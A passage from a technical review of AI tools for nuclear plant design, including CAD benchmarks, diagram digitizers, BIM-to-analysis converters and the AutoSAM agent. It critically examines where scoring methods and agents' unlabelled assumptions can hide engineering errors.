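AI models have improved since Wang and colleagues ran their tests. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) reports results from 24 September 2026 for 13 combinations of an AI model and agent software. The authors' company, gNucleus AI, publishes the benchmark. Each agent had to produce an editable CAD model in FreeCAD, with a history of its construction steps.

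| Task | Number of tasks | Best system | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a part from text | 30 | Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Code | 55.48% |
| Build a part from text, then a modified version | 30 | GPT-6 Astra with Codex | 44.37% |
| Build a part from an engineering drawing | 40 | Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Code | 84.66% |

Each score combines shape similarity with a check that named dimensions are correct, normally to within 1 per cent. For a part with ten or more dimensions, each one that is wrong or cannot be found by the checker lowers the dimension score by a tenth of its full value, and ten such failures reduce the whole part's score to zero. Of 1,300 attempts, 393 scored zero, and only 15 of the 100 tasks had any perfect scores.

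This scoring is strict and sometimes unfair. Shape similarity depends partly on how the CAD program divides a surface into faces, so a correct part built in an unusual way can lose marks. But the scoring reflects what an engineer needs better than overlap alone does. On a trussed plate with 86 named dimensions, Fable 5.1 scored 0.999, while Opus 5.5 with the same agent software scored zero because 12 dimensions were wrong or missing.

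Dimension checks can also miss differences in shape. On a connector with 44 named dimensions, two systems passed every dimension check but scored only 0.265 for shape similarity. The low score may come partly from how the scorer treats faces, but a reviewer should still look at the whole part as well as the list of dimensions.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. GPT-6 Astra took about 14 minutes per task and cost about $3, which leaves plenty of money to pay an engineer to check the result.

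Most of these tests involve single parts. *MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests 106 designs with several components, including chairs, tables and business card holders. GPT-6 Astra's code ran for 99 per cent of them, but only 57.55 per cent passed the benchmark's combined success measure. The most common problems included missing connections and the wrong type of joint. GPT-5.5's pass rate was 34.91 per cent, so progress is fast. But a reviewer who saw only that Astra's code ran would have accepted dozens of faulty designs.

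### How a high score can hide a missing hole

Suppose that a specification calls for a steel plate 1 m long, 1 m wide and 0.1 m thick, with a 50 mm hole through it for a drain. The language model leaves out the hole. The correct plate has a volume of:

0.1 m³ − π × (0.025 m)² × 0.1 m ≈ 0.0998 m³

The generated plate fills 0.1 m³ and contains all of the correct plate, which fills 0.0998 m³. The overlap is therefore 0.0998 ÷ 0.1, or 99.8 per cent, which is higher than CADSmith's median even though the drain is blocked.

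| Check | Result for the plate without the hole |
|---|---|
| Outer dimensions | Identical to the correct plate |
| Overlap | 99.8% |
| Surface distance on Text2CAD-Bench's scale | About 0.2 worse, against random variation of about 9 |
| Largest surface error | 50 mm |
| Number of faces | 6 instead of 7 |
| Number of holes | 0 instead of 1 |

The surface distance barely changes because the wall of the hole makes up less than 1 per cent of the plate's surface. Even two identical plates would score about 9, since the software compares two random sets of 30,000 points, and the effect of the missing hole would be too small to distinguish from that random variation.

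The largest surface error, or Hausdorff distance, is much more useful here. It is the greatest distance from any point on one surface to the nearest point on the other. Halfway through the plate, the wall of the missing hole is 50 mm from the nearest surface of the generated part. *TraceCAD* (2026) reports Hausdorff distance alongside average surface distance to show the most severe local error.

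Real outputs show the same problem. *DrawScore* (2026) compares the lines that generated and correct parts would produce in engineering drawings. Of 1,007 parts with an overlap of at least 0.95, 190 scored below 0.95 on the drawing comparison. The study also introduced errors deliberately, including bolt holes shifted by 0.9 mm, which has almost no effect on overlap but may stop the bolts from fitting.

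Overlap and surface distance also require a correct model for comparison, which a project designing a new part does not have. A reviewer has to work from the specification, so it makes more sense to turn each requirement into a separate check, such as "one through-hole, 50 mm in diameter, at this position". *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* (2026) takes this approach, with 5,937 automatic checks for 200 samples, or about 30 each. As with CurieLM's requirements, anything missing from the list goes unchecked.

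### What studies of human feedback measured

Sadik and Bujny (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop*, asked GPT-4.5 to model a single L-shaped bracket from progressively more detailed inputs. They scored each result on its volume, surface area, dimensions and alignment with the correct bracket.

| Input | Combined score | Largest surface error |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing with three views | 0.45 | 33.2 |
| Isometric sketch | 0.56 | 14.1 |
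| Structured list of parts and dimensions | 0.76 | 22.4 |
| Corrected code | 1.00 | 0 |

With the structured list, the model got the volume, surface area and dimensions exactly right but rotated one arm of the bracket. The alignment scores revealed the error, and a person fixed it by changing a few numbers in the code.

This is a good example of why readable code helps. However, Sadik and Bujny say that they corrected the code by hand, without further use of the language model, so the perfect final score mostly shows that a person who knew the right answer could reach it. They also claim that numerical feedback led to the correct shape much faster than visual inspection alone, but the study gives no times and no results from a group that used only visual inspection.

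Yadav, Kumar and Muley (2026), in *Exploratory Analysis of Generative AI in Automated CAD Design of Mechanical Parts*, ran 14 tests in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote code for OpenSCAD, another script-based CAD program. Eleven eventually succeeded. When the model tried to make a gear from a description alone, it failed after three attempts and 318 seconds. With an example of correct code in the prompt, it succeeded on the second attempt, after a total of 19 seconds. The model also failed to make a screw thread without an example but succeeded with one. It had no example for a helical spring and failed after three attempts.

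This is better evidence for giving the model a good example than for keeping a person in the loop, though Yadav and colleagues present it as support for the latter. Software could supply the example through retrieval, as CADSmith does.

Neither study measured how often a reviewer who does not know the correct answer notices a faulty part, which is the more important number for nuclear work.

### What the benchmarks leave out

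None of these benchmarks lists nuclear parts as a category, and their papers describe no nuclear examples. The industrial parts are mostly brackets, flanges, gears and similar components. Some of these resemble parts in a power plant, but the tests do not cover the requirements that make nuclear components difficult to design.

Tolerances are a large gap. A CAD model might give the pipe's wall thickness as 9.25 mm, but common standards for seamless steel pipe allow the delivered wall to be up to 12.5 per cent thinner, or about 8.1 mm. An engineer has to show that 8.1 mm, less an allowance for corrosion, is still enough for the design pressure. The required thickness depends on the pressure, temperature, material and design code, so a CAD model can match the reference geometry perfectly and still have a wall that is too thin.

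Some newer tests include basic manufacturing checks. *CADEngBench* (2026) checks the size, depth and position of holes, and whether walls are too thin to make. It does not evaluate tolerances, surface finish or certification of the manufacturing process. MUSE specifies materials and measures the clearance between some components, but a vision model judges the strength of each design from drawings, without a stress calculation.

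Text2CAD-Bench, CADSmith and Parametric CAD Bench test one part at a time, so they also can't test whether a welder or inspector could reach a welded joint. Even the largest assemblies in MUSE are much simpler than a building full of pipes, cables and supports, where most of a plant's layout problems arise.

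## From plant diagrams to three-dimensional layouts and structural models

Before anyone lays out a building's pipes, engineers draw piping and instrumentation diagrams (P&IDs) to record how its systems connect. Standard symbols represent pumps, valves, heat exchangers and instruments, lines between them represent pipes, and arrows show the direction of flow. Most items have a tag number, and pipes are usually marked with their size. The diagram for our cooling-water pipe would show a 10-inch line running from two pumps to the heat exchanger, with the valves and flow meter in between.

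### What a diagram leaves out

A P&ID is not drawn to scale, and neighbouring symbols may represent equipment on different floors. It does not normally give pipe lengths or the positions of equipment and supports.

The omitted details affect the pressure loss. Friction in 100 metres of straight pipe caused a loss of about 16 kilopascals. The same diagram could describe a layout with the pumps close to the heat exchanger or one with the pumps at the far end of the building. If the first layout has a 60-metre route, the friction loss is about 10 kilopascals. If the second has a 140-metre route, the loss is about 22 kilopascals, and the extra bends add more.

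A tool that turns a P&ID into a three-dimensional layout therefore has to make new design decisions. A reviewer can compare the layout with the diagram to confirm that the right items connect, but has to judge separately whether the route leaves space for maintenance and whether both pumps are in a room that could flood.

### What is public about Alchemy

INL has published very little about Alchemy, its tool for this step. The programme for Idaho National Laboratory's *2026 Digital Engineering Conference* (2026) lists a 20-minute talk by Harleen Sandhu on 12 May, "Alchemy: A Model-Based Approach for 2D to 3D Autonomous Nuclear System Design", but gives no abstract. The laboratory's list of research goals mentions Alchemy only as a tool for autonomous CAD. Neither source explains what kind of two-dimensional input Alchemy takes, how it chooses positions, whether it uses a language model or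 how well it works.

Idaho National Laboratory (INL) has described several earlier projects with similar aims. *Digital Engineering and Advanced Construction at NRIC* (Schoonover, 2023) set out a plan to turn two-dimensional planning schematics into three-dimensional building models. The source would be a systems-engineering model, which stores a plant's components and connections as linked data. *Digital Engineering* (Suyderhoud and Schoonover, 2024) reported a prototype called Auto Plant Design and a planned test version that would use AI. INL's *2025 Digital Engineering Conference* (2025) included a talk by Nicholas Crowder on generating building designs from systems-engineering diagrams.

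INL does not say whether any of these projects became Alchemy, so they are weak evidence of what Alchemy can do. When INL publishes results, the most useful detail will be where the positions and pipe routes come from, since a P&ID does not contain them.

### Tools that read diagrams

Other tools handle an earlier step, extracting information from the drawings. *Generative AI Agentic Architecture for Nuclear Safety Analysis* (Yadav, 2026) presents a P&ID digitizer from INL that is part of AEGIS, a system of AI agents for safety analysis. The nuclear industry has thousands of old P&IDs, many of them low-resolution scans that are hard for existing software to read. On a faint scan, the dot that marks a junction may disappear, making two connected pipes look as if they only cross. The text of Yadav's slides gives no accuracy figure for the digitizer.

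Old drawings also follow different standards, which makes them hard to interpret for software that relies on recognising fixed symbols. *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (2026) proposes extracting the equipment tags and working out the connections with language models that can read images, without reproducing the drawing. Extracting connections seems a sensible target for safety work, because a reviewer can check each one against the original.

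Argonne National Laboratory uses a similar model in PRO-AID, a program that diagnoses faults in operating plants. The model reads an image of a P&ID and writes an input file that defines the components, sensors and connections. It learns the required syntax from the program's documentation and reference diagrams. PRO-AID then assembles a physics model from a library of standard parts, such as pumps, valves and heat exchangers, and compares this physics model with sensor readings to find faults.

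PRO-AID can work from a P&ID alone partly because it adjusts its model parameters while the plant is running, so sensor readings can make up for some of what the diagram omits. A design tool has no plant to take readings from, so somebody has to provide the missing lengths and heights.

Argonne reports that PRO-AID diagnosed faulty sensors and other anomalies at a test facility and on several light-water reactors, but it gives no accuracy figure for the step that reads the diagram.

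The clearest figures come from outside the nuclear industry. In *Automating the Expansion of Instrument Typicals in Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs)*, Shteriyanov and colleagues (2025) tested a method that finds shorthand symbols for groups of instruments and produces a full instrument list. On diagrams from large industrial projects, more than 98 per cent of the items it extracted were correct (precision), and it found more than 99 per cent of the items that were there (recall).

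Those are good results, but on a plant with 5,000 instruments, software with 99 per cent recall and 98 per cent precision would still miss 50 instruments and add about 100 wrong entries. Listing instruments is also a narrow task, and a high score on it is little evidence that software can trace every pipe on a poor scan of a nuclear drawing.

### From a building model to a structural model

Once a layout exists, engineers have to show that its pipes and structures can carry their loads. Designers usually keep the layout in a building information model (BIM), a three-dimensional model whose objects can also store data such as material and supplier. Structural analysts need a finite-element model, which represents the structure as a mesh of small elements.

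Suyderhoud and Schoonover say that one engineer typically builds the BIM and another recreates the same model in the analysis software. INL's National Reactor Innovation Center (NRIC), which helps companies demonstrate new reactors, aims to automate this conversion and cut the time needed to prepare a model for earthquake analysis by about half. *NRIC's Digital Transformation* describes a converter for ordinary steel-framed buildings, with support for piping and curved concrete containments planned for later.

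*BIM Interoperability Tool for Improving IFC-based Model Data Exchange* (Crowder, Sandhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for piping developed at INL and North Carolina State University. It works with Industry Foundation Classes (IFC), an open file format for building models. The researchers drew a small system of four straight pipes and three elbows in the design program Revit, then tried to open it in two analysis programs. SAP2000 imported none of the parts, while RFEM imported the elbows incorrectly and lost the materials and cross-sections.

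A design file usually represents a pipe as a solid object, while the analysis needs a line with a cross-section attached. The converter finds the line, measures the cross-section and writes a file that analysis software can read. It uses fixed rules rather than a language model.

Sandhu, Ashe and colleagues (2024), in *Automation in Digital Engineering Solutions for Nuclear Design-Construction Integration Using FEM-BIM Interoperability*, added automatic structural analysis. Together, the two papers show how much the software has to assume or ask for:

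| Information | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Position of straight pipes | Design file |
| Wall thickness | Design file if the pipe is hollow; otherwise the nearest standard "Schedule 40" pipe |
| Tee joints | Direction and cross-section of the neighbouring pipes |
| Steel grade | User's choice, or S355 if the file does not specify one |
| Supports | User's choice, or all ends fixed |
| Mesh size | User's choice, or a default value of 1 |
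| Type of analysis | User's choice |

The wall-thickness rule matters because design files often show pipes as solid cylinders. The rule gives the right thickness for our 10-inch pipe, since the usual wall is Schedule 40. But if the project had chosen the thinner Schedule 20 (6.35 mm), the converter would model the pipe as about 40 per cent too stiff in bending.

The default steel is also a questionable choice for piping. S355 is a structural grade that starts to deform permanently at about 355 megapascals (MPa), compared with about 240 MPa for A106 Grade B, a common pipe steel. An analyst who kept the default could greatly overestimate the pipe's strength.

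Crowder and colleagues' converter colours a part yellow if it has assumed the steel grade and red if it has assumed both the type of material and the grade. The colours help prompt a reviewer to check these assumptions, but they apply only to materials, so a pipe with an assumed wall thickness could look the same as one with a known thickness.

### How the researchers checked the conversion

Crowder and colleagues imported the converted piping model into three analysis programs, SAP2000, RFEM and ANSYS. All three recognised the parts and connected them properly. The researchers concluded that the model needed only minimal rework, mainly to correct the materials and check the elbow sizes. This is much better than losing every pipe, but the paper doesn't report how long the rework took.

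The test was also an easy one for the wall-thickness rule. The original file labelled all four straight pipes as Schedule 40, which is the converter's default, so the converter would have produced the right wall thickness even without thickness data.

Sandhu and colleagues ran the whole process, from reading the design file to calculating the natural frequencies (the rates at which a structure tends to vibrate). It took 13 seconds for a small structure, 17 seconds for a piping system and 21 seconds for a larger structure. The piping system's lowest natural frequency was 37.07 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second).

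They do not report comparing these frequencies with measurements or with another engineer's independently built model, so the test does not show that the supports are modeled correctly.

### How one support setting changes the answer

Supports are a particular concern because the design file cannot provide the constraints that the analysis needs, as Sandhu and colleagues explain. If the user does not enter these constraints, the software treats every end of the system as fixed.

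Suppose that our water-filled pipe spans 7 metres between two supports. With simple supports, the pipe rests at each end and is free to rotate there. With fixed ends, the supports also prevent rotation. The sag at mid-span is:

simple supports: 5wL⁴ ÷ (384EI)

fixed ends: wL⁴ ÷ (384EI)

Here w is the weight per metre, L is the span, E is the stiffness of the steel and I describes how the shape of the cross-section resists bending. The pipe and water weigh about 1,090 newtons per metre. With E = 200 gigapascals and I = 6.67 × 10⁻⁵ m⁴, the results are:

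| | Simple supports | Fixed ends |
|---|---|---|
| Sag at mid-span | 2.6 mm | 0.5 mm |
| Largest bending moment | 6.7 kN·m, at mid-span | 4.5 kN·m, at the supports |
| Lowest natural frequency | 11 Hz | 25 Hz |

The pipe has the same length, diameter, wall thickness and material in both columns, so a reviewer who checked only the geometry would not notice a wrong choice of supports. If the real supports are simple, choosing fixed ends makes the calculated sag one-fifth of the correct value and the largest bending moment a third too low.

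The change in frequency matters for earthquakes because US nuclear engineers have traditionally treated equipment as rigid if its lowest frequency is above about 33 Hz. Rigid equipment moves with the building instead of amplifying the shaking. A single span with fixed ends and a calculated frequency of 37 Hz would have a frequency of only about 16 Hz on simple supports. Sandhu and colleagues' piping system has bends, so this ratio does not apply to it exactly, and they do not say which supports they used. But a wrong support could easily move a pipe's frequency across the 33 Hz threshold.

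Assuming fixed ends can also overstate the stress in a pipe. If the ends also prevent the pipe from expanding along its length, warming it by 10 °C produces a calculated stress of about 24 MPa, more than the stress from its weight. Most of that stress would not exist if the real supports let the pipe slide. Since the same default can be optimistic for one load and pessimistic for another, it would be better for the software to stop until an engineer has entered each support.

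### Design changes on site

Converting a model quickly is especially valuable during construction. Nuclear buildings are crowded, and a crew may find that a cable tray is where a pipe support should go. *Finite Element Models to Building Information Models* (Ashe, Bodda and colleagues, 2025) cites research that identified design changes as the largest cause of delay in nuclear projects, followed by human error. It adds that changes on site increase the risk of error because people have to make them quickly.

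Suppose the crew moves one support of our pipe by half a metre, which lengthens the span from 7 to 7.5 metres. Sag depends on the fourth power of the span, so it increases by about 32 per cent. The pipe may still be safe, but someone has to repeat the analysis before the move can be approved. With an automatic converter, a construction engineer could get a preliminary answer in less than a minute and send a promising change to the structural engineer for final approval. The formal review would still take time.

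Ashe, Sandhu and colleagues, in *Finite Element and Building Information Modeling Interoperability*, hope that such analyses will also help regulators accept small construction deviations that do not increase the overall risk. This could avoid expensive rework, but it would mean relying more on the model and therefore on its supports.

Changes to the analyst's model also have to get back to the construction team. Ashe and Sandhu's group writes that no available program offers complete two-way conversion. In the 2025 paper, Ashe and colleagues converted a simple piping model from ANSYS back into Revit. They also built a program that compares two versions of an ANSYS piping model and colours the differences: orange for changes in geometry or material, red for moved parts, green for additions and purple for deletions.

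They demonstrated the program on a simple system and on a pipe from EBR-II, an experimental US reactor. It found a shortened pipe, a new steel grade, a smaller diameter and an added nozzle. Neither demonstration changed only the type of support. The program does compare supports, but they list no colour for a support that has changed from simple to fixed, so a reviewer should also read the text file that records the changes.

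## From design reports to a plant cooling model: AutoSAM

The lengths and heights in a finished layout are also inputs to a second kind of analysis model, which calculates how coolant moves through the plant. An analyst could work out the flow in our cooling-water pipe by hand, but in a reactor's main coolant circuit, the pumps, heat exchangers and parallel channels all affect one another. Analysts therefore use a system code, a program that simulates the whole circuit at once.

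*AutoSAM* (Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent from Texas A&M University and Argonne National Laboratory that reads design documents and writes the input file for SAM, one of these codes.

### What SAM calculates

SAM (System Analysis Module) is Argonne's code for advanced reactors cooled by fluids such as liquid sodium or molten salt instead of ordinary water. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2025) explain that it uses the MOOSE framework and gives up some detail so that engineers can simulate a whole plant quickly. Argonne National Laboratory's *System Analysis Module* lists it among the codes in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis bundle. The commission also uses SAM in licensing work, so a wrong number in an input file could affect a safety decision.

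SAM mostly treats a pipe or channel as a line and calculates one average speed, pressure and temperature at each point along it. For coolant rising through a vertical channel, the equations in simplified form are:

mass: ∂ρ/∂t + ∂(ρu)/∂z = 0

momentum: ρ(∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂z) = −∂p/∂z − ρg − (f/D)(ρu²/2)

energy: ρc(∂T/∂t + u ∂T/∂z) = q

Here t is time, z is height, and ρ, u, p and T are the coolant's density, speed, pressure and temperature. D is the channel's effective diameter, f is a friction factor, g is the acceleration due to gravity, c is the specific heat and q is the heat that enters each cubic metre of coolant per second. Each bend, junction or orifice lowers the pressure by a further Kρu²/2, where K is a form-loss coefficient that the analyst supplies. Once conditions stop changing, the energy equation becomes the heat balance we used to calculate the pipe's flow rate of 120 kg/s.

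### What an input file contains

A SAM input file is a text file divided into blocks. The components block is the most important because it defines the pipes, pumps, heat exchangers and core channels, how they connect, and the conditions at the edges of the model. Other blocks give the starting temperature and pressure, the properties of the coolant and solid materials, any quantities that change with time, the solver settings and the results to save.

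Idaho National Laboratory's *Molten Salt Reactor Experiment (MSRE) SAM Modeling* describes an input file that experts wrote for a small reactor that Oak Ridge operated in the 1960s. Part of one entry reads:

```
  eos = hx_salt_eos
  v_bc = 1.6
  T_bc = 824.8167
```

These lines specify which salt enters the heat exchanger's tubes, its speed in metres per second and its temperature in kelvin, but not where the numbers came from. The model's description cites four Oak Ridge reports dated between 1964 and 1973. An analyst starting from scratch would have to find the right values in them, convert the units and resolve any discrepancies.

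Models of newer designs also need a lot of data. Idaho National Laboratory's *Advanced Burner Test Reactor (ABTR)* describes an expert-made SAM model of a proposed 250-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor. The model's core has five channels, and the main table for them contains 45 numbers. The analyst also has to enter data for the pumps, pools and heat exchangers. Abulawi and colleagues say one model of a complex system can take days or weeks to prepare, but they do not report how long the same work takes with AutoSAM.

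### How AutoSAM builds the file

AutoSAM is a single agent with seven tools. For a project with reports and diagrams, it works as follows:

1. Nougat, a model that Meta AI trained on scientific papers, reads each PDF page as an image and reconstructs the text, tables and equations. The software stores them in chunks with the file name and page number.
2. Nougat cannot interpret figures, so a model that reads images describes the diagrams and plots on each page in words. Another tool does the same for separate image files.
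3. The software turns every chunk and description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the agent needs a value, retrieval returns the closest matches. One permanent collection holds SAM's user guide and theory manual, and another holds the project's own documents.
4. The agent writes the values it has found, with their sources, into an intermediate representation in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data. An engineer can check, correct and add to this file.
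5. The agent combines the YAML file with any spreadsheets and writes the SAM input file.
6. A validation tool looks for missing blocks. It can also check units, connections between components, and initial and boundary conditions.
7. A person runs SAM and reports any errors to the agent, which can then correct the file.

The last step was manual in this study. Abulawi and colleagues have since worked on automating it and have built a tool and a database for resolving errors.

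The YAML file is the most useful part of the design for a reviewer. For our cooling-water pipe, a good intermediate representation might look like this (the layout is invented, and AutoSAM's may differ):

```yaml
inside_diameter:
  value: 254.5
  unit: mm
  source: pipe specification, page 4
  status: extracted
roughness:
  value: 0.045
  unit: mm
  source: none
  status: assumed
bend_loss_coefficient:
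  value: null
  status: missing
```

A piping engineer who has never used SAM could review this. The engineer can check the diameter against page 4, decide whether 0.045 mm is reasonable for this pipe, and see that the bend loss is still missing.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026), which uses a similar intermediate file for a different kind of simulation, warns that a specification can satisfy every formatting rule and still fail to represent the real system. In its workflow, a person therefore reviews the file before the simulation runs.

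Abulawi and colleagues say that generating the YAML file enforces human review in AutoSAM, but they describe no mechanism that stops the agent until a named person has approved the file. An engineer in a hurry could presumably let the agent continue without reviewing it.

The other weakness is that the language model fills in missing information after the engineer has reviewed the YAML file. Its instructions for writing the input file are to "infer and synthesize all missing blocks, functions, boundary conditions, and solver parameters", so the final input may contain values that were not in the version the engineer approved.

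Assuming values is reasonable for solver settings, because a design report won't specify a time step. But a boundary condition, such as the temperature of the incoming coolant, describes the plant itself and should come from a document or an engineer. The instructions ask for comments in the finished file, and in the two reactor tests the agent labelled values it had assumed. Abulawi and colleagues do not report how many values it assumed, or whether anyone checked that it had labelled them all.

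### The four test cases

Abulawi and colleagues tested AutoSAM on four models of increasing difficulty. All four ran.

| Test case | Documents supplied | Behaviour the authors expected |
|---|---|---|
| One-metre vertical sodium pipe with no heating | Spreadsheet | Same temperature at both ends; pressure falls along the pipe |
| Fuel channel with temperature feedback | Spreadsheet | Fuel warms and levels off; reactivity falls and levels off |
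| Core of the Advanced Burner Test Reactor | Diagram and PDF | Flow divides unevenly among five channels; pressure falls; sodium warms |
| Primary loop of the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment | Diagram, PDF and extra data from the user | Salt is hottest near the core outlet and cools in the heat exchanger; the coolant on the other side warms; temperatures settle |

In the second case, the sodium entering the channel warms from 628.15 to 728.15 kelvin over 10 seconds. The fuel produces no heat of its own, which makes the result easier to interpret. In this model, reactivity, which measures whether the chain reaction is growing or shrinking, falls as the fuel gets hotter.

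The third case is a simplified core. Sodium enters at 3.25 metres per second and 628 kelvin, splits into five channels that together add 250 megawatts of heat, and recombines before it leaves. The agent had to get the layout from the diagram and the operating conditions from the PDF.

In the fourth case, the agent had to reconstruct a closed loop with a core, a pump, a heat exchanger and connecting pipes. The documents were incomplete, so the user supplied another file with component dimensions and pump data.

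These are sensible tests of whether the agent can assemble a model. Abulawi and colleagues say the agent had not seen any of the cases before. However, Idaho National Laboratory has published expert-made SAM models of both reactors, so the underlying language model's training data may have included similar input files. The tests are still valid, but this possible overlap makes it harder to predict how AutoSAM would do on a new reactor.

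### Are the results validated?

Abulawi and colleagues conclude that the results are "consistent with expected thermal-hydraulic behavior". They call some of the expected trends "validation criteria", but they report no comparison with measurements or with a model that a person built. Checking for expected trends shows only whether the results are plausible, and it would miss many wrong inputs.

The sodium pipe comes closest to a test with a known answer, because without heating the sodium must leave at its inlet temperature. But that would also be true if the agent had entered the wrong diameter, speed or even coolant. The pressure would still fall along the pipe, though by a different amount.

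The fuel channel could have been checked more strictly. The fuel produces no heat, so it should end up at the temperature of the incoming sodium, 100 degrees hotter than at the start. The final change in reactivity should therefore be 100 times the feedback coefficient. The authors mention only the direction and shape of the curve, which would look right even if the coefficient were ten times too large.

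The same problem affects the molten-salt loop. In Idaho National Laboratory's published model, the core adds 10 megawatts to the salt, which enters at 908 kelvin and leaves at 937. With the specific heat from the input file, the flow must be:

10,000,000 W ÷ (2,010 J/kg·K × 29 K) ≈ 172 kg/s

If an agent wrote an input that produced only half this flow, the salt would warm by 58 degrees instead of 29. The model would still pass all four checks: the salt would be hottest near the core outlet, it would cool in the heat exchanger, the coolant on the other side would warm, and the temperatures would settle.

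*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes this problem in a real project, in which a beginner used language models to build a MOOSE simulation of a furnace for growing graphene. One model set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The check at that stage covered the pattern of the flow but not its magnitude, so the error remained for another 13 prompts. Chiang and He call this "silent drift" and recommend calculating such values independently instead of judging whether the result looks right.

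Conservation checks have a similar limit. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) used language models to set up simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. The request was to inject 2 kilograms per second for four years and then stop. Some generated inputs specified 5 or 10 kilograms per second with no stop, but they passed the mass-balance check because the stored gas matched the gas injected. The researchers now separately compare the input and the results with the original request.

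Both reactor cases offered better comparisons. The Advanced Burner Test Reactor is only a conceptual design, so it has no measurements, but it does have a reference model. Rui Hu, who co-wrote the AutoSAM paper, is also the contact person for the version published by Idaho National Laboratory. That model covers much more of the plant than AutoSAM's, but an engineer could at least compare the data and flow for each core channel.

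The Molten Salt Reactor Experiment was a working reactor, so models of it can be validated. Its operators deliberately changed the reactivity at power levels of 1, 5 and 8 megawatts, and Idaho National Laboratory describes a SAM model of the 5-megawatt test. A model written by AutoSAM could be checked against the recorded change in power. Abulawi and colleagues leave to future work both comparison with human-made models and validation methods that a regulator might accept.

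### What the extraction figures count

Abulawi and colleagues also report that AutoSAM used 100 per cent of the structured data, extracted about 88 per cent of the data in PDF text and recovered 100 per cent of the geometry in diagrams. The three figures count different things:

| Source | Test cases | What the authors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | Pipe and fuel channel | Supplied values used in the input file | 79 of 79 |
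| PDF text | Both reactors | Expected items extracted | 45 of 51 |
| Diagrams | Both reactors | Positions and lengths recovered | 37 of 37 |

The spreadsheet figure is the least surprising, because AutoSAM gives the language model the whole spreadsheet. With a PDF, the model receives only the passages that retrieval selects, so values in lower-ranked passages may never reach it. That could explain some of the six missing items, though Abulawi and colleagues do not identify them or give a cause.

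The perfect score on diagrams includes positions and lengths that the agent inferred, some by simple arithmetic. The molten-salt diagram gave coordinates for the corners and ends of the loop, so the agent could calculate the length of each pipe. Ordinary piping and instrumentation diagrams don't have such coordinates, so this result does not show that AutoSAM could extract lengths from them.

All three samples are small. If the 51 text items were a random sample from similar documents, the true extraction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77 to 94 per cent. The items came from only two test cases, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Abulawi and colleagues say the counts are meant to describe how information moves through the system and are not a formal assessment of its performance, but the abstract reports them without that caveat.

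### When six values are missing

If an analyst needs 50 values from a set of reports and the tool finds 44 of them (88 per cent), six are still missing. How those six are handled matters more than the percentage.

If the tool marks the six as missing and stops, the analyst knows which values to look for. If it fills them in and labels them as assumptions, the analyst can check those six first, and the model can run in the meantime. But if it fills them in without labels, the analyst has a file of 50 values that looks complete and no way to tell which six the language model made up.

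Spot checks would not help much. An analyst who compared 10 of the 50 values, chosen at random, with the reports would find about one of the six on average, and would have about a 24 per cent chance of finding none. To be sure of finding all six, the analyst would have to check every value.

Running the model may not reveal the gaps either. Abulawi and colleagues say the six items missing from their tests did not prevent the models from running. They suggest human review or extra data from the user in such cases, but do not say how each gap was filled.

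The consequences depend on which values are missing. In Idaho National Laboratory's sodium-reactor model, one channel represents 81 assemblies that contain no fuel. Its inlet has a form-loss coefficient of 11,100, which restricts the flow so that most of the sodium goes to the fuel. This channel carries about 2 per cent of the flow, according to a rough estimate that includes only wall friction and inlet losses. If the coefficient were missing and a tool set it to zero, the share would rise to about a third. With the same total flow, the sodium passing the fuel would warm by about 50 per cent more than it should, and an experienced analyst would probably notice.

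A more plausible guess could be harder to catch. The coefficient for the outer fuel channel is 13.2. If the tool guessed 8, the model would give the outer fuel perhaps 5 to 10 per cent too much sodium and make it look cooler than it is. But the flow would still divide unevenly, the pressure fall and the sodium warm, as expected.

A value of this kind caused trouble in AutoSAM's sodium-reactor case. A user noticed that the pressure was too high, and the agent traced the problem to a wrong form-loss value, recommended a correction and updated the file. Abulawi and colleagues present this as an example of the agent's ability to reason about physics. The agent did find the cause, but only after the wrong value had got into the model and a person had noticed the high pressure.

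One way to avoid unlabelled guesses is to give more of the work to ordinary software. Taverniers and colleagues use fixed rules to build parts of the input. Whenever these rules supply a default, the software records the component, the value and the reason. In their tests on two flow problems, a language model given documentation and examples produced 20 correctly formatted inputs out of 20, but none passed all the checks. When fixed rules also calculated the starting conditions and well controls, all 20 passed.

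However, their log does not include values that the language model wrote itself, so its guesses can still go unrecorded. For a tool like AutoSAM, a simple program could compare the finished input file with the approved YAML file and list every number that appears only in the input file. The engineer would then review that list before anyone ran the simulation.

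## From prompts to multiphysics simulations: MOOSEnger

SAM calculates one average temperature at each point along a channel, which is enough for a coolant circuit. An engineer who wants to know how hot the middle of the fuel gets, or how far a hot duct bends, needs a more detailed model. For this, engineers at INL usually use MOOSE, the framework on which SAM is built. MOOSE can solve several kinds of physics together, such as heat flow and the stresses it causes. *Accelerating nuclear energy deployment using MOOSE-based simulation tools* (Permann, 2024) describes a Department of Energy programme in which four national laboratories build most of their reactor simulation tools on MOOSE.

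MOOSEnger is INL's agent for MOOSE. A user describes a problem in ordinary language, and the agent writes, repairs and runs an input file.

### How the blocks of an input file depend on one another

Suppose that an engineer wants the temperature inside a flat slab of fuel, 10 mm thick and cooled equally on both sides. The two halves behave identically, so the model needs only the 5 mm from the middle to one surface. The input file could look like this:

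```
[Mesh]
  [slab]
    type = GeneratedMeshGenerator
    dim = 1
    xmax = 0.005
    nx = 50
  []
[]
[Variables]
  [T]
  []
[]
[Kernels]
  [conduction]
    type = HeatConduction
    variable = T
  []
  [heating]
    type = BodyForce
    variable = T
    value = 1e8
  []
[]
[Materials]
  [fuel]
    type = HeatConductionMaterial
    thermal_conductivity = 3
  []
[]
[BCs]
  [surface]
    type = DirichletBC
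    variable = T
    boundary = right
    value = 600
  []
[]
[Executioner]
  type = Steady
[]
[Outputs]
  exodus = true
[]
```

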